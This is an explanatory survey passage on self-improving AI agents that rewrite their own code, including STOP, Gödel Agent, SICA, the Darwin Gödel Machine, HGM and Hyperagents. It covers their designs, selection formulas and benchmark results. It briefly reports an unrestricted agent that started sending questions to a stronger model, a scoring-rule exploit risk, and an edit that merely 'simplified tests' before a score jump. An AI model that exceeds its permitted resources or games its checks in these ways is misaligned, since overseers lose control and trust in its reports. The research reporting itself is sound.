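Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, took a more direct approach, which was to score a program by how well it improves other programs. They call such a program an improver. It takes a utility function u that scores solutions, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution

s′ = I(u, s, L),

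ideally one with a much higher score. The solutions in their experiments are pieces of code. The researchers wrote the first improver, I₀, themselves, and it is very simple. It puts the solution and a description of the scoring rule into a prompt, asks the model for several better versions, scores each of them with u and returns the best.

The score of an improver, which Zelikman and colleagues call its meta-utility, is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks D:

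û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

An improver is also a piece of code, and û is a way of scoring it. It can therefore serve as its own input:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

In the first round, I₀ puts its own source code where a solution would normally go and prompts the model for better versions. Each reply is a candidate improver. I₀ runs every candidate on the tasks, averages the scores of the solutions it produces, and returns the best candidate as I₁. In the second round, I₁ does the same to its own code, using whatever search method it now contains. The process takes a lot of compute, because scoring one candidate requires running it on every task, and each run makes its own calls to the model.

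The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks some positions in a ten-bit string and labels the string 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the rule picks the first, third and fourth positions, the string 1011001000 gets the label 1. Some labels in the training examples are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. During self-improvement, the model had access to the improver's code but not the puzzle, so it could not tailor the improver to parity.

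Across five runs with GPT-4, the average meta-utility on new instances of the puzzle rose over one to three rounds. The seed improver started at about 61 per cent. A simple alternative, which repeatedly requested changes until its budget ran out and kept the best one, reached 64.2 per cent. Zelikman and colleagues then ran an improver from the fourth round on five other tasks without adapting it further.

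| Task | Starting solution | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

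This comes close to the swap test from the first section, because both improvers start from the same solutions and work on tasks that played no part in selecting them. However, some of the gain may come from using more of the same allowance of model calls. The seed improver requests one batch of candidates and stops, while an example that Zelikman and colleagues print from the tenth round keeps the three best solutions and continues calling the model until its allowance runs out or it stops making progress. Knowing how to use the allowance is arguably part of being a good improver, but it is a more modest skill than the 3-SAT result might suggest.

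The same loop could improve a program or ruin it, depending on the model. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell from round to round, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. Its ideas were often reasonable, but it implemented them badly. One of its improvers replaced strings at random with a small probability per line, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver's own longer code. Mixtral, an open-weight model, also made its improvers worse, but more slowly, because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation. GPT-4, by contrast, came up with search methods resembling some that researchers published only after its training data ended in 2021. These results reflect what models could do in 2023.

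Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the model's weights never change. STOP needs tasks that a computer can score quickly, and a flawed scoring rule can favour programs that exploit the flaw.

### Changes in memory, in a task and on disk

Later systems applied self-editing to agents that answer exam questions or repair software. They differ in how much of the program the agent can change, when it makes changes, and whether those changes carry over to later runs.

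| System | What it can change | When | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | Between rounds | The latest improver |
| Gödel Agent | Its method of solving tasks and its method of changing itself | While it is running | Patched functions in memory |
| Live-SWE-agent | Tools, which it writes as scripts | During a task | Nothing after the task |
| SICA | Its whole codebase, including prompts and sub-agents | Between benchmark runs | Edited files, which later versions start from |

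*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent replace its own functions without restarting, a technique programmers call monkey patching. Python stores a running program's functions in memory under their names, so a program can attach new code to an existing name, and the next call to that name runs the new code. A call already in progress finishes with the old code, so Yin and colleagues wrote the agent's main procedure as a function that calls itself rather than as a loop. Each pass ends with a new call, which uses any changed code.

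The agent has four basic actions: reading its own code, measuring its performance, updating its code and starting another pass. In the notation of the paper, with π for the method of solving tasks, I for the method of making changes, r for the measured performance and g for the goal, each update is

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g).

Since I appears on both sides, the agent can rewrite or break the code that does the rewriting. In 100 trials on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, 4 per cent ended in a crash, typically after the agent had damaged its own improvement code. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 per cent of the trials, and 14 per cent finished worse than they started. When a step fails, the scaffold includes the error message in the next pass. Without this feature, accuracy on MGSM was 49.4 per cent instead of 64.2.

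Gödel Agent was compared mainly with Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed program designs new agents. All systems in this comparison used GPT-3.5. Gödel Agent began with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, which scores 28.0 per cent on the MGSM benchmark, and improved to 64.2 per cent, while Meta Agent Search reached 53.4 per cent. On three other benchmarks, Gödel Agent led by 1.5 points or less, which is within or close to the margin of error. A version without restrictions reached 90.6 per cent on MGSM, but mainly because the agent had started sending questions to GPT-4o, a stronger model. In another experiment, the agent had to combine four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its prompts, it wrote a conventional search program that solved every puzzle without using the language model.

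Patches in memory disappear when the process ends, unless something saves them. Live-SWE-agent's changes disappear even sooner, at the end of each task. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line. They added instructions on writing tools and, after every step, a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. A tool is a script that the agent saves and runs. The agent adds these tools without changing the scaffold's own loop.

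One of these tools is a string-replacement editor much like the patch above. The standard command for such edits, sed, reports success even when the text to be replaced isn't in the file, so an agent can believe it has fixed something it hasn't changed. The agent's own editor prints a warning instead. Other tools are useful only for a particular job, such as a script that converts library catalogue records from an unreadable format into text. The agent could hardly have written that script in advance, because it discovered the need for it only while working on the bug.

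Letting the agent write its own tools raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 74.2 to 77.4 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with mini-SWE-agent running the same models. On SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent beat SWE-agent, a hand-built scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines, by 45.8 per cent to 43.6, again with the same model. An experiment on 50 tasks suggests that the reminder matters, since the agent scored 76 per cent with it and 64 per cent without it. But the total gain from tools on those tasks was 14 points, about three times the gain on the full benchmark with the same model, so the size of the reminder's effect is doubtful.

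As with STOP, a weak model did worse. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44 to 14 per cent on the same 50 tasks because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Live-SWE-agent changes only what the first section called its working state. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would make the change last.

SICA's changes do last. The agent edits the files of its own repository, and later versions start from the edited files. It makes no distinction between the agent that solves tasks and the meta agent that improves it. In each round, the best version so far looks through the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and implements it. Robeyns and colleagues define "best" by a formula that rewards speed and thrift as well as accuracy:

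U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and U halved if the agent runs out of time. A version that solves half its problems at $2 and 120 seconds each gets 0.60. One that solves 60 per cent of them at $5 and 240 seconds gets only 0.475, so SICA would build on the version that solves fewer problems.

SICA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of its work, and a run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000. Its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 per cent, scored by a starting version that the time limit handicapped, to a peak of 53 per cent. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, which counts for less under the benchmark's usual rules. SICA barely improved on mathematics and science questions, because the reasoning model it used already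 did well on its own.

The rise was also uneven. The score jumped from 22 to 38 per cent after the fourth edit, which SICA described as only simplifying some tests. It fell from 44 to 27 per cent after the thirteenth edit, then rose to 53 per cent after the fourteenth. Swings like these suggest that chance plays a large part in any single score on 50 tasks, although the later versions did better overall.

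Ten of SICA's fourteen edits concern how it changes files, and the other four concern how it finds code. Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get the agent to come up with new ideas. Early suggestions tended to shape later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often continued with variations on it. Each variation required a long editing session and another run through the benchmarks.

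## Searching among many versions of an agent

An agent that rewrites itself needs a rule for choosing which version to rewrite next. The simplest rule is to take the newest. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their coding agent, keeping only the latest version that could still edit code. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20 to 23 per cent, and its score on Polyglot was still 14 per cent.

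Under this rule, damage accumulates, because a rewrite that makes the agent a slightly worse programmer also makes it worse at writing the next rewrite, and there is no earlier version to return to. SICA, from the previous section, avoids this problem by always building on its best version so far. But some improvements take two steps, and the first may lower the score. Suppose an agent would do better if it made three attempts at each bug and picked the best one. An edit that adds the extra attempts but no way to choose among them uses more time and may well lower the score. SICA would then return to the earlier version and might never reach the second edit.

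The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) can instead start the next rewrite from any version in its archive.

### One round of the DGM

The archive begins with a single agent, which Zhang and colleagues kept simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. The agent has a frozen language model and two tools. One tool runs commands in a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. The other can view files, create new ones and replace the entire contents of existing ones. A prompt gives the model the location of the code, the problem to solve and instructions for running the project's tests.

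In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive and a benchmark task that the parent failed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the failure. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. Its prompt contains the parent's source code, the log of the failed attempt, the patch that the parent submitted, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. From these, o1 must propose one improvement that would help with any project. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the code for it.

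o1's input includes the hidden tests, so its output could reveal the answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

A new version, or child, is tested in stages, with ten tasks in the first and fifty in the second. It gets another 140 if it has solved over 40 per cent of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. The full set of 200 tasks has limited variety, since 153 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and the rest from two other Python projects.

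In the SWE-bench run, about 41 of the 80 new versions (51.3 per cent) could still edit code and so entered the archive.

### How the DGM picks a parent

The DGM picks parents at random, but with unequal chances. For an agent i that solves a share αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ working children, the chance pᵢ comes from three formulas:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

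The quantity s is higher for agents with higher scores. It equals 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks and drops quickly for agents that solve fewer. The quantity h is higher for agents with fewer working children. It is 1 for an agent with none, 1/2 for an agent with one and 1/3 for an agent with two. The last formula scales the products so that the chances add up to one.

Here are the chances for an invented archive of three agents:

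| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | s × h | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

Agent B is the most likely to be picked, although A has a better score, because A already has four working children. Without them, A's chance would be 63 per cent. Agent C scores no higher than the DGM's starting agent did on SWE-bench, but the program would still pick it about once in every 17 draws. So if an improvement takes two steps and the first lowers the score, the lower-scoring version can still become a parent.

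The rule counts only working children, so a parent whose children are all broken keeps its full bonus, and the program may keep choosing it. The rule also ignores how good the working children are, so an agent with four excellent children and an agent with four poor ones are equally likely to be chosen if their own scores are equal.

### What 80 rounds produced

On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solving the tasks and writing the patches. OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent, scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet again wrote the patches, but o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved the exercises. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark of 225. The full-benchmark figure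 is fairer because a search that keeps the version with the best result on 50 exercises will tend to pick one whose score was partly luck.

Zhang and colleagues published the patches that led to the best SWE-bench agent. One of them adds a check on the agent's work before it submits a solution. The new code lists the files the agent changed and rejects the solution if there are none or if all of them are tests. After a rejection, it restores the project to its original state and has the agent try again, with a note in the prompt about the earlier failure, for up to three attempts in total. The check detects a test folder only at the top level of a project, so it can count a test file deeper down as a real change to the program.

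Other patches let the agent view a range of lines and replace a single passage, as in the previous section's example. Later versions made several attempts at a task, each informed by the earlier ones, and used another model call to pick the best. Together, these ordinary engineering improvements more than doubled the score.

The path to the best agent included two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, credits some weaker ancestors with features that led to later breakthroughs. That may be true, but chance can change a score on 60 tasks by several points, so a version that scored lower than its parent may have been just as good. Runs without the archive give stronger evidence that the archive helps.

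### Removing the archive or the self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the DGM. The first has no archive and always edits the newest working agent, as described at the start of this section. The second, a greedy version, keeps the archive but always picks the agent with the best score, as SICA does. The third keeps the meta agent fixed, so the starting agent writes the patches for every agent.

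| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The result for the fixed meta agent is the most direct evidence about recursion. Although the agent writing the patches never improved, the search still achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 points of its 24-point gain on Polyglot. Most of the DGM's improvement therefore required a competent coding agent, many attempts, a benchmark and an archive, but not self-improvement in the strict sense.

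The remaining ten points or so could come from better patch writers, as Zhang and colleagues argue. In the full DGM, 51.3 per cent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent with the fixed meta agent, which suggests that the evolved agents broke their code less often. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the full SWE-bench run also cost about twice as much as the run with the fixed meta agent. The comparison is also not quite the swap test from the first section, which would give an early and a late patch writer the same agent to improve. Here the two searches diverged from the first rounds, and each patch writer worked on agents from its own archive.

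### What the agent could not change

The DGM could rewrite its agents' tools, prompts and workflow, but not the program that ran the search. The formula for choosing parents, the rule for entering the archive and the benchmark did not change from what Zhang and colleagues had set. The models also stayed the same, because the DGM did not update their weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later systems might rewrite their own training programs or search rules.

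The instructions to o1 were also fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026), which builds on the DGM, calls this step handcrafted and a limit on recursion. An agent could get better at carrying out proposals but could not improve how o1 came up with them. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do the diagnosis itself.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM's formula is based on the assumption that an agent with a good score will make a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption using data from finished searches. For each agent, they compared the score that the DGM or SICA would have used to judge it with the best score that any of its descendants reached. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the benchmark and the method of calculation, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would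 mean that the two scores always rose and fell together in proportion. An agent's own score is therefore only a weak guide to how well its descendants will do.

Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges agents by their families. It takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley and his concept of a clade, a group made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as

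CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with a′ ranging over the clade of a at the end of the search,

where U(a′) is the share of benchmark tasks that agent a′ solves. CMP is thus the score one can expect from the best agent that a's family will have produced by the time the budget runs out. An agent that is mediocre at fixing bugs but good at writing better versions of itself would have a high CMP.

The true value depends on rewrites that have not happened yet, so HGM estimates it from the results so far:

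estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade.

Suppose agent A passed 6 of its 10 tests, and its two children passed 3 of 10 each. Agent B passed 4 of 10, and its two children passed 6 and 8. A scored higher than B, but HGM favours B because B's family passed 18 of 30 tests and A's passed 12. Using 30 results instead of 10 also makes each estimate less sensitive to luck.

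This estimate is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best agent in the clade. The estimate would therefore be too low for a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones. HGM partly corrects for this by testing agents more often if they are doing well, which gives their results more weight in the average.

HGM chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for making choices when evidence is limited. For each agent, the program randomly draws a success rate that is plausible given its clade's results, then rewrites the agent with the highest draw. If a clade has passed only 2 of 3 tests, its true success rate could be high or low, so its draws vary widely and are sometimes the highest. The draws for a clade that has passed 200 of 300 all fall near two-thirds. As the budget runs down, the program narrows all the draws so that it chooses from the leading clades more often.

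HGM also separates testing from rewriting. In the DGM, a child that can still edit code gets its full set of tests even if it fails the first nine. HGM runs one test at a time and decides after each whether to test some agent again or create a new one. It creates a new one when

N^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the archive,

where N is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

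Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the proof-based design from the previous section. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses none of the budget and that every rewrite uses one unit of it. The theorem does not cover HGM's estimate of CMP, whose quality has to be measured. In the finished searches, the estimate's correlation with the best score among an agent's descendants ranged from 0.51 to 0.87. To make this a fair prediction, Wang and colleagues left out the test results most closely tied to that best score. The lowest correlation comes from SWE-bench when every agent counts equally, where HGM's lead over SICA's measure is small because SICA's reached 0.44.

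In a direct comparison on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM, the DGM and SICA all started from the same agent, which scored 40.0 per cent, and had a budget of 800 tests. GPT-5 wrote the changes and the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. HGM reached 56.7 per cent, the DGM 53.3 and SICA 50.0, although SICA got stuck on repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, with two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, HGM raised the score from 20.3 per cent to 30.5, the DGM to 27.1 and SICA to 25.4. HGM's lead over the DGM was about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. Its saving in computer time was clearer. HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, while the DGM used 1,231 and 2,385. Some of that saving probably comes from starting a new test or rewrite as soon as a processor is free, rather than from HGM's use of clades.

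A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini, HGM raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, but these were the same tasks that had guided the search. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, of which 207 were new to it. It scored 40.1 per cent on the new tasks, compared with 34.8 for the starting agent. SWE-agent, the leading hand-built scaffold on that benchmark, solved one task fewer with the same model, scoring 39.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this human-level agent design, which is fair if it means matching the best scaffold that people had submitted.

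### Sharing across branches

HGM still grows a family tree in which each agent inherits only from its own ancestors. If one branch develops a good search tool and another a good editor, no agent has both until one branch reinvents the other's tool. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GEA, that lets branches learn from each other. In each round, GEA picks two parents and gives each of them both parents' records. These include each parent's patches to its own code and a failed attempt at a task, with the log and result of that attempt. Each parent then produces a child from its own code, but can use ideas from its partner.

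GEA looks for parents that are both good and unusual. It compares agents by which tasks they solve, and defines an agent's novelty as its average distance from the four agents most like it. The selection score is

score = performance × √novelty.

An agent that solves 60 per cent of its tasks but closely resembles its neighbours, with a novelty of 0.04, scores 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12. An agent that solves 40 per cent but has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.4 × √0.16 = 0.16, so it ranks higher.

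Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own implementation of the DGM, letting each system create 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot. GEA scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, against 56.7 and 68.3 per cent for the DGM. Both systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so it is hard to tell how much of GEA's rise from 20.0 to 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified came from a better scaffold and how much from a better model. The comparison between the two systems is fairer, since both switched at the same stage, but they may have been scored on different sets of tasks. GEA's 71.0 per cent matches 355 of the benchmark's 500 tasks but is not a possible score on 60 tasks, while the DGM's 56.7 per cent matches 34 out of 60 but is not possible on 500.

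The history of individual tools is better evidence that sharing helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool improvements that mattered for the SWE-bench scores. GEA's best agent had eight of them, and the DGM's best agent had five. The DGM also found the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. GEA's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the DGM's.

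Weng and colleagues also put bugs into agents by hand and counted the rounds it took to fix them. GEA needed 1.4 rounds on average and the DGM needed 5. In GEA, the broken agent could learn from the records of a working partner, so the result mainly confirms that repairs are easier with a working example.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence each parent works from. In the DGM and HGM, a rewrite starts from one failed task, and a single failure can have many explanations. MGM sometimes gives the agent records of its own attempts at two different tasks, so it can look for a weakness that affects both. At other times, it shows the agent how a different branch attempted the same task. If the other agent succeeded where this one failed, this one tries to work out what the other did differently and adapts its own code accordingly, without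 copying the other's files. These comparisons require two branches to have tried the same task, so when MGM chooses what to test next, it favours tasks that at least one agent has already failed.

A simple model shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose a failed task depends on six parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a one in six chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only the faulty part and one other with the first, choosing between those two raises the chance to one in two. *Mendel Gödel Machine* proves a general version of this result, but the proof assumes that the evidence is sound. If the two failures have different causes, comparing them may lead the agent to a part that works.

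In the experiments, MGM and HGM each had 200 tests and 24 rewrites, and both used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the Polyglot sample, HGM raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 per cent, and MGM raised it to 93.2. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both started at 68.3 per cent; HGM reached 73.3 and MGM 78.3. That gap is only three tasks, but the Polyglot gap is much too large to dismiss, and MGM's agent also scored 93.3 per cent on the full set of 225 Polyglot exercises.

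The agent that MGM developed on Polyglot also scored higher than the starting agent and HGM's agent on benchmarks not used in the search. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, it scored 26.7 per cent, compared with 16.7 for the starting agent and 13.3 for HGM's. On tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers projects in several programming languages, it scored 55.0 per cent, compared with 41.7 for the starting agent and 43.3 for HGM's.

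It is less clear which part of MGM produced the large gain. MGM scored 79.7 per cent on the Polyglot sample without the comparison between tasks, and 74.6 per cent without the comparison between branches. The second score is slightly lower than that of HGM, which uses neither comparison. Each comparison alone added almost nothing, and the large gain appeared only when MGM used both. The two may reinforce each other, or the full version may have had an unusually good run. *Mendel Gödel Machine* acknowledges that the expense of such experiments limited the number of independent runs, and that the variation between runs remains uncertain.

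## Rewriting the part that proposes the changes

The DGM cannot rewrite the step that proposes changes, because its instructions to o1 are fixed. *Hyperagents*, a paper from March 2026 revised in November, describes a system that can rewrite this step. Jenny Zhang, first author of the DGM paper, developed it with seven colleagues during an internship at Meta.

### Why coding agents are a special case

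A self-improving agent must be able to do the benchmark task, and also to work out from its failures what to change in its own program and make that change. In the DGM, these two skills overlap because both are programming.

The overlap disappears when the task is something like grading students' solutions to mathematics problems. Suppose a rewrite adds a checklist to the agent's grading prompt, and its marks then agree with experts' marks more often. The checklist does not help the agent read a log, find a faulty function or write Python, so a search that favours accurate grading doesn't particularly favour agents that are good at editing code.

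The highest-scoring agent may not be the one with the most room to improve. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to create new versions of existing agents from four pools. The highest-scoring agent did not gain the most on average in any of the pools, which fits the evidence behind HGM.

A second program could improve the editor, but that program's design would limit what the editor could become. Improving the second program would take a third, and however many levels the designers add, the top one would stay as they wrote it.

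*Hyperagents* avoids this regress by letting the editor edit itself. STOP's improver similarly took its own code as input. In *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), five agents use the same procedure to rewrite the task instructions on a fast cycle and the instructions for diagnosing failures and making edits on a slower one.

### One program for both jobs

A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program. The system that evolves such programs, DGM-Hyperagents or DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive. In simplified form, its loop is:

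```
archive ← first hyperagent and its score
repeat:
    parent ← choose from archive, by score and number of working children
    child  ← parent's meta agent edits a copy of parent's program
    score  ← run child's task agent on the tasks
    if child still runs: add child and its score to archive
```

The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task agent sends the input to the language model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also gets the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

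| The hyperagent can edit | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts of both agents | The language model |
| Tools and the code that reads the model's replies | The tasks and the program that scores them |
| Memory, logging and error handling | The rule for choosing parents |
| The order and number of model calls, within a time limit | The number of rounds |

*Hyperagents* reports that the meta agents developed several practices without being asked to. Some versions wrote code to analyse earlier results before making an edit, and to keep a history of scores. Others saved notes for later versions. In one note, from a run on reviewing papers, the agent recorded that version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and attributed this to over-correction in the previous edit. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection.

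The loop doesn't score the meta agent directly. A hyperagent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its own task score, so a version with an excellent meta agent but a mediocre task agent gets no immediate credit for the meta agent. That meta agent spreads only if the version's children, which inherit it, do well. STOP, by contrast, scores its improvers directly.

In a side experiment, the researchers let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the hyperagents reinvented a version of a well-known formula that gives a bonus to options tried less often. The rewritten rules averaged 0.491 on the two tasks described below, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

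### Results on code, papers and robots

Zhang's team ran each version of DGM-H five times and reported medians with 95 per cent confidence intervals, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the five results. With so few runs, that method gives an interval that stretches from the worst run to the best.

On Polyglot, DGM-H and the DGM used the same models and each ran for 80 rounds. DGM-H's median score rose from 14.0 to 34.0 per cent (interval 30.0 to 38.0) on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent (23.1 to 28.0) on the full benchmark. The DGM's final scores were slightly higher, at 38.0 and 30.7 per cent. Making the meta agent editable therefore gave no clear advantage in coding, although DGM-H worked without a purpose-written diagnosis prompt.

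The other two tasks are less like ordinary software repair. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while the robot learns by trial and error. During the search, the reward function had to make a four-legged robot walk forward, but in the final test it had to make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

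The agents worked on both tasks in the same run of 100 rounds. The table gives scores on the final tests, with intervals in brackets. For the customized DGM, the researchers rewrote the diagnosis prompt by hand to suit the new tasks.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Customized DGM | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
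| DGM-H, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting score of 0.0 on paper review makes the gain look larger than it was. The first hyperagent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, and *Hyperagents* acknowledges that part of the early improvement came from fixing this. One later version accepted 99 per cent of papers and was right about 49 per cent of the time, which suggests that roughly half the papers in that set were acceptances. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so the gain over guessing is about 20 points.

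DGM-H beat the original DGM significantly on both tasks, but its lead over the customized DGM was not statistically significant. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. With five pairs, it can give a p-value below 0.05 only if it is one-sided and the same system wins every pair, so it could easily miss a real difference. The safer conclusion is that DGM-H did about as well as the DGM with a hand-tailored diagnosis prompt, while saving the work of tailoring it.

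The robots' behavior is a more concrete sign of better reward design. A reward for height alone teaches the robot to stand tall, which is how the human-written solution scored 0.348. Jumping takes the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, and a reward for height penalizes crouching. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote reward functions that led to jumping, while those written by the customized DGM's agents often led only to standing.

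Freezing the meta agent hurt performance far more here than in the DGM's coding experiments, where the search with a fixed meta agent still achieved most of the full system's gain. One likely reason is that the DGM's fixed agent could use o1's diagnosis, whereas the frozen meta agent in DGM-H had only its one-sentence instruction. The ablation is good evidence that the first meta agent was poor and later ones were better, but improving on a competent meta agent would be harder.

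### Measuring the improver separately

To measure the meta agent's contribution on its own, *Hyperagents* defines improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new agents, editing A or any of its descendants. M itself does not change. Then

imp@k = max score(A′) − score(A), with A′ ranging over the new agents.

Suppose A scores 0.20, and M produces three agents that score 0.15, 0.35 and 0.30. Then imp@3 is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. In the experiments, the researchers chose the best agent on one set of tasks and measured its gain on another, which makes a lucky score less likely to inflate the result. If the agent that scored 0.30 had done best on the first set, the reported imp@3 would have been 0.10.

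They used this measure to test whether meta agents from the paper and robot runs would work on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For each problem, the agent receives a candidate solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its marks that match those of human experts.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. They chose each one by how much its descendants had improved on its score, rather than by the score itself. They averaged these gains after multiplying each by 0.6 for every generation separating the descendant from the hyperagent. A descendant two generations later that scored 0.10 higher would count as a gain of 0.10 × 0.6² = 0.036 in the average.

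The transferred hyperagents initially scored 0.0 on grading. After 50 rounds with the meta agent frozen, their median imp@50 was 0.630. Agents from the customized DGM went through the same procedure and had a median of 0.0. Zhang's team then split the hyperagents and transferred only one half at a time:

| Transferred part | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
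| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Comparing the first and third rows comes very close to the swap test for recursion. Both conditions start from the same task agent, run for the same number of rounds and use a task that was not used to develop the meta agent. The worst run with a transferred meta agent gained 0.55, while the best run without one gained 0.13. This is strong evidence that the procedure for making improvements had improved, and that its improvement was not specific to papers or robots.

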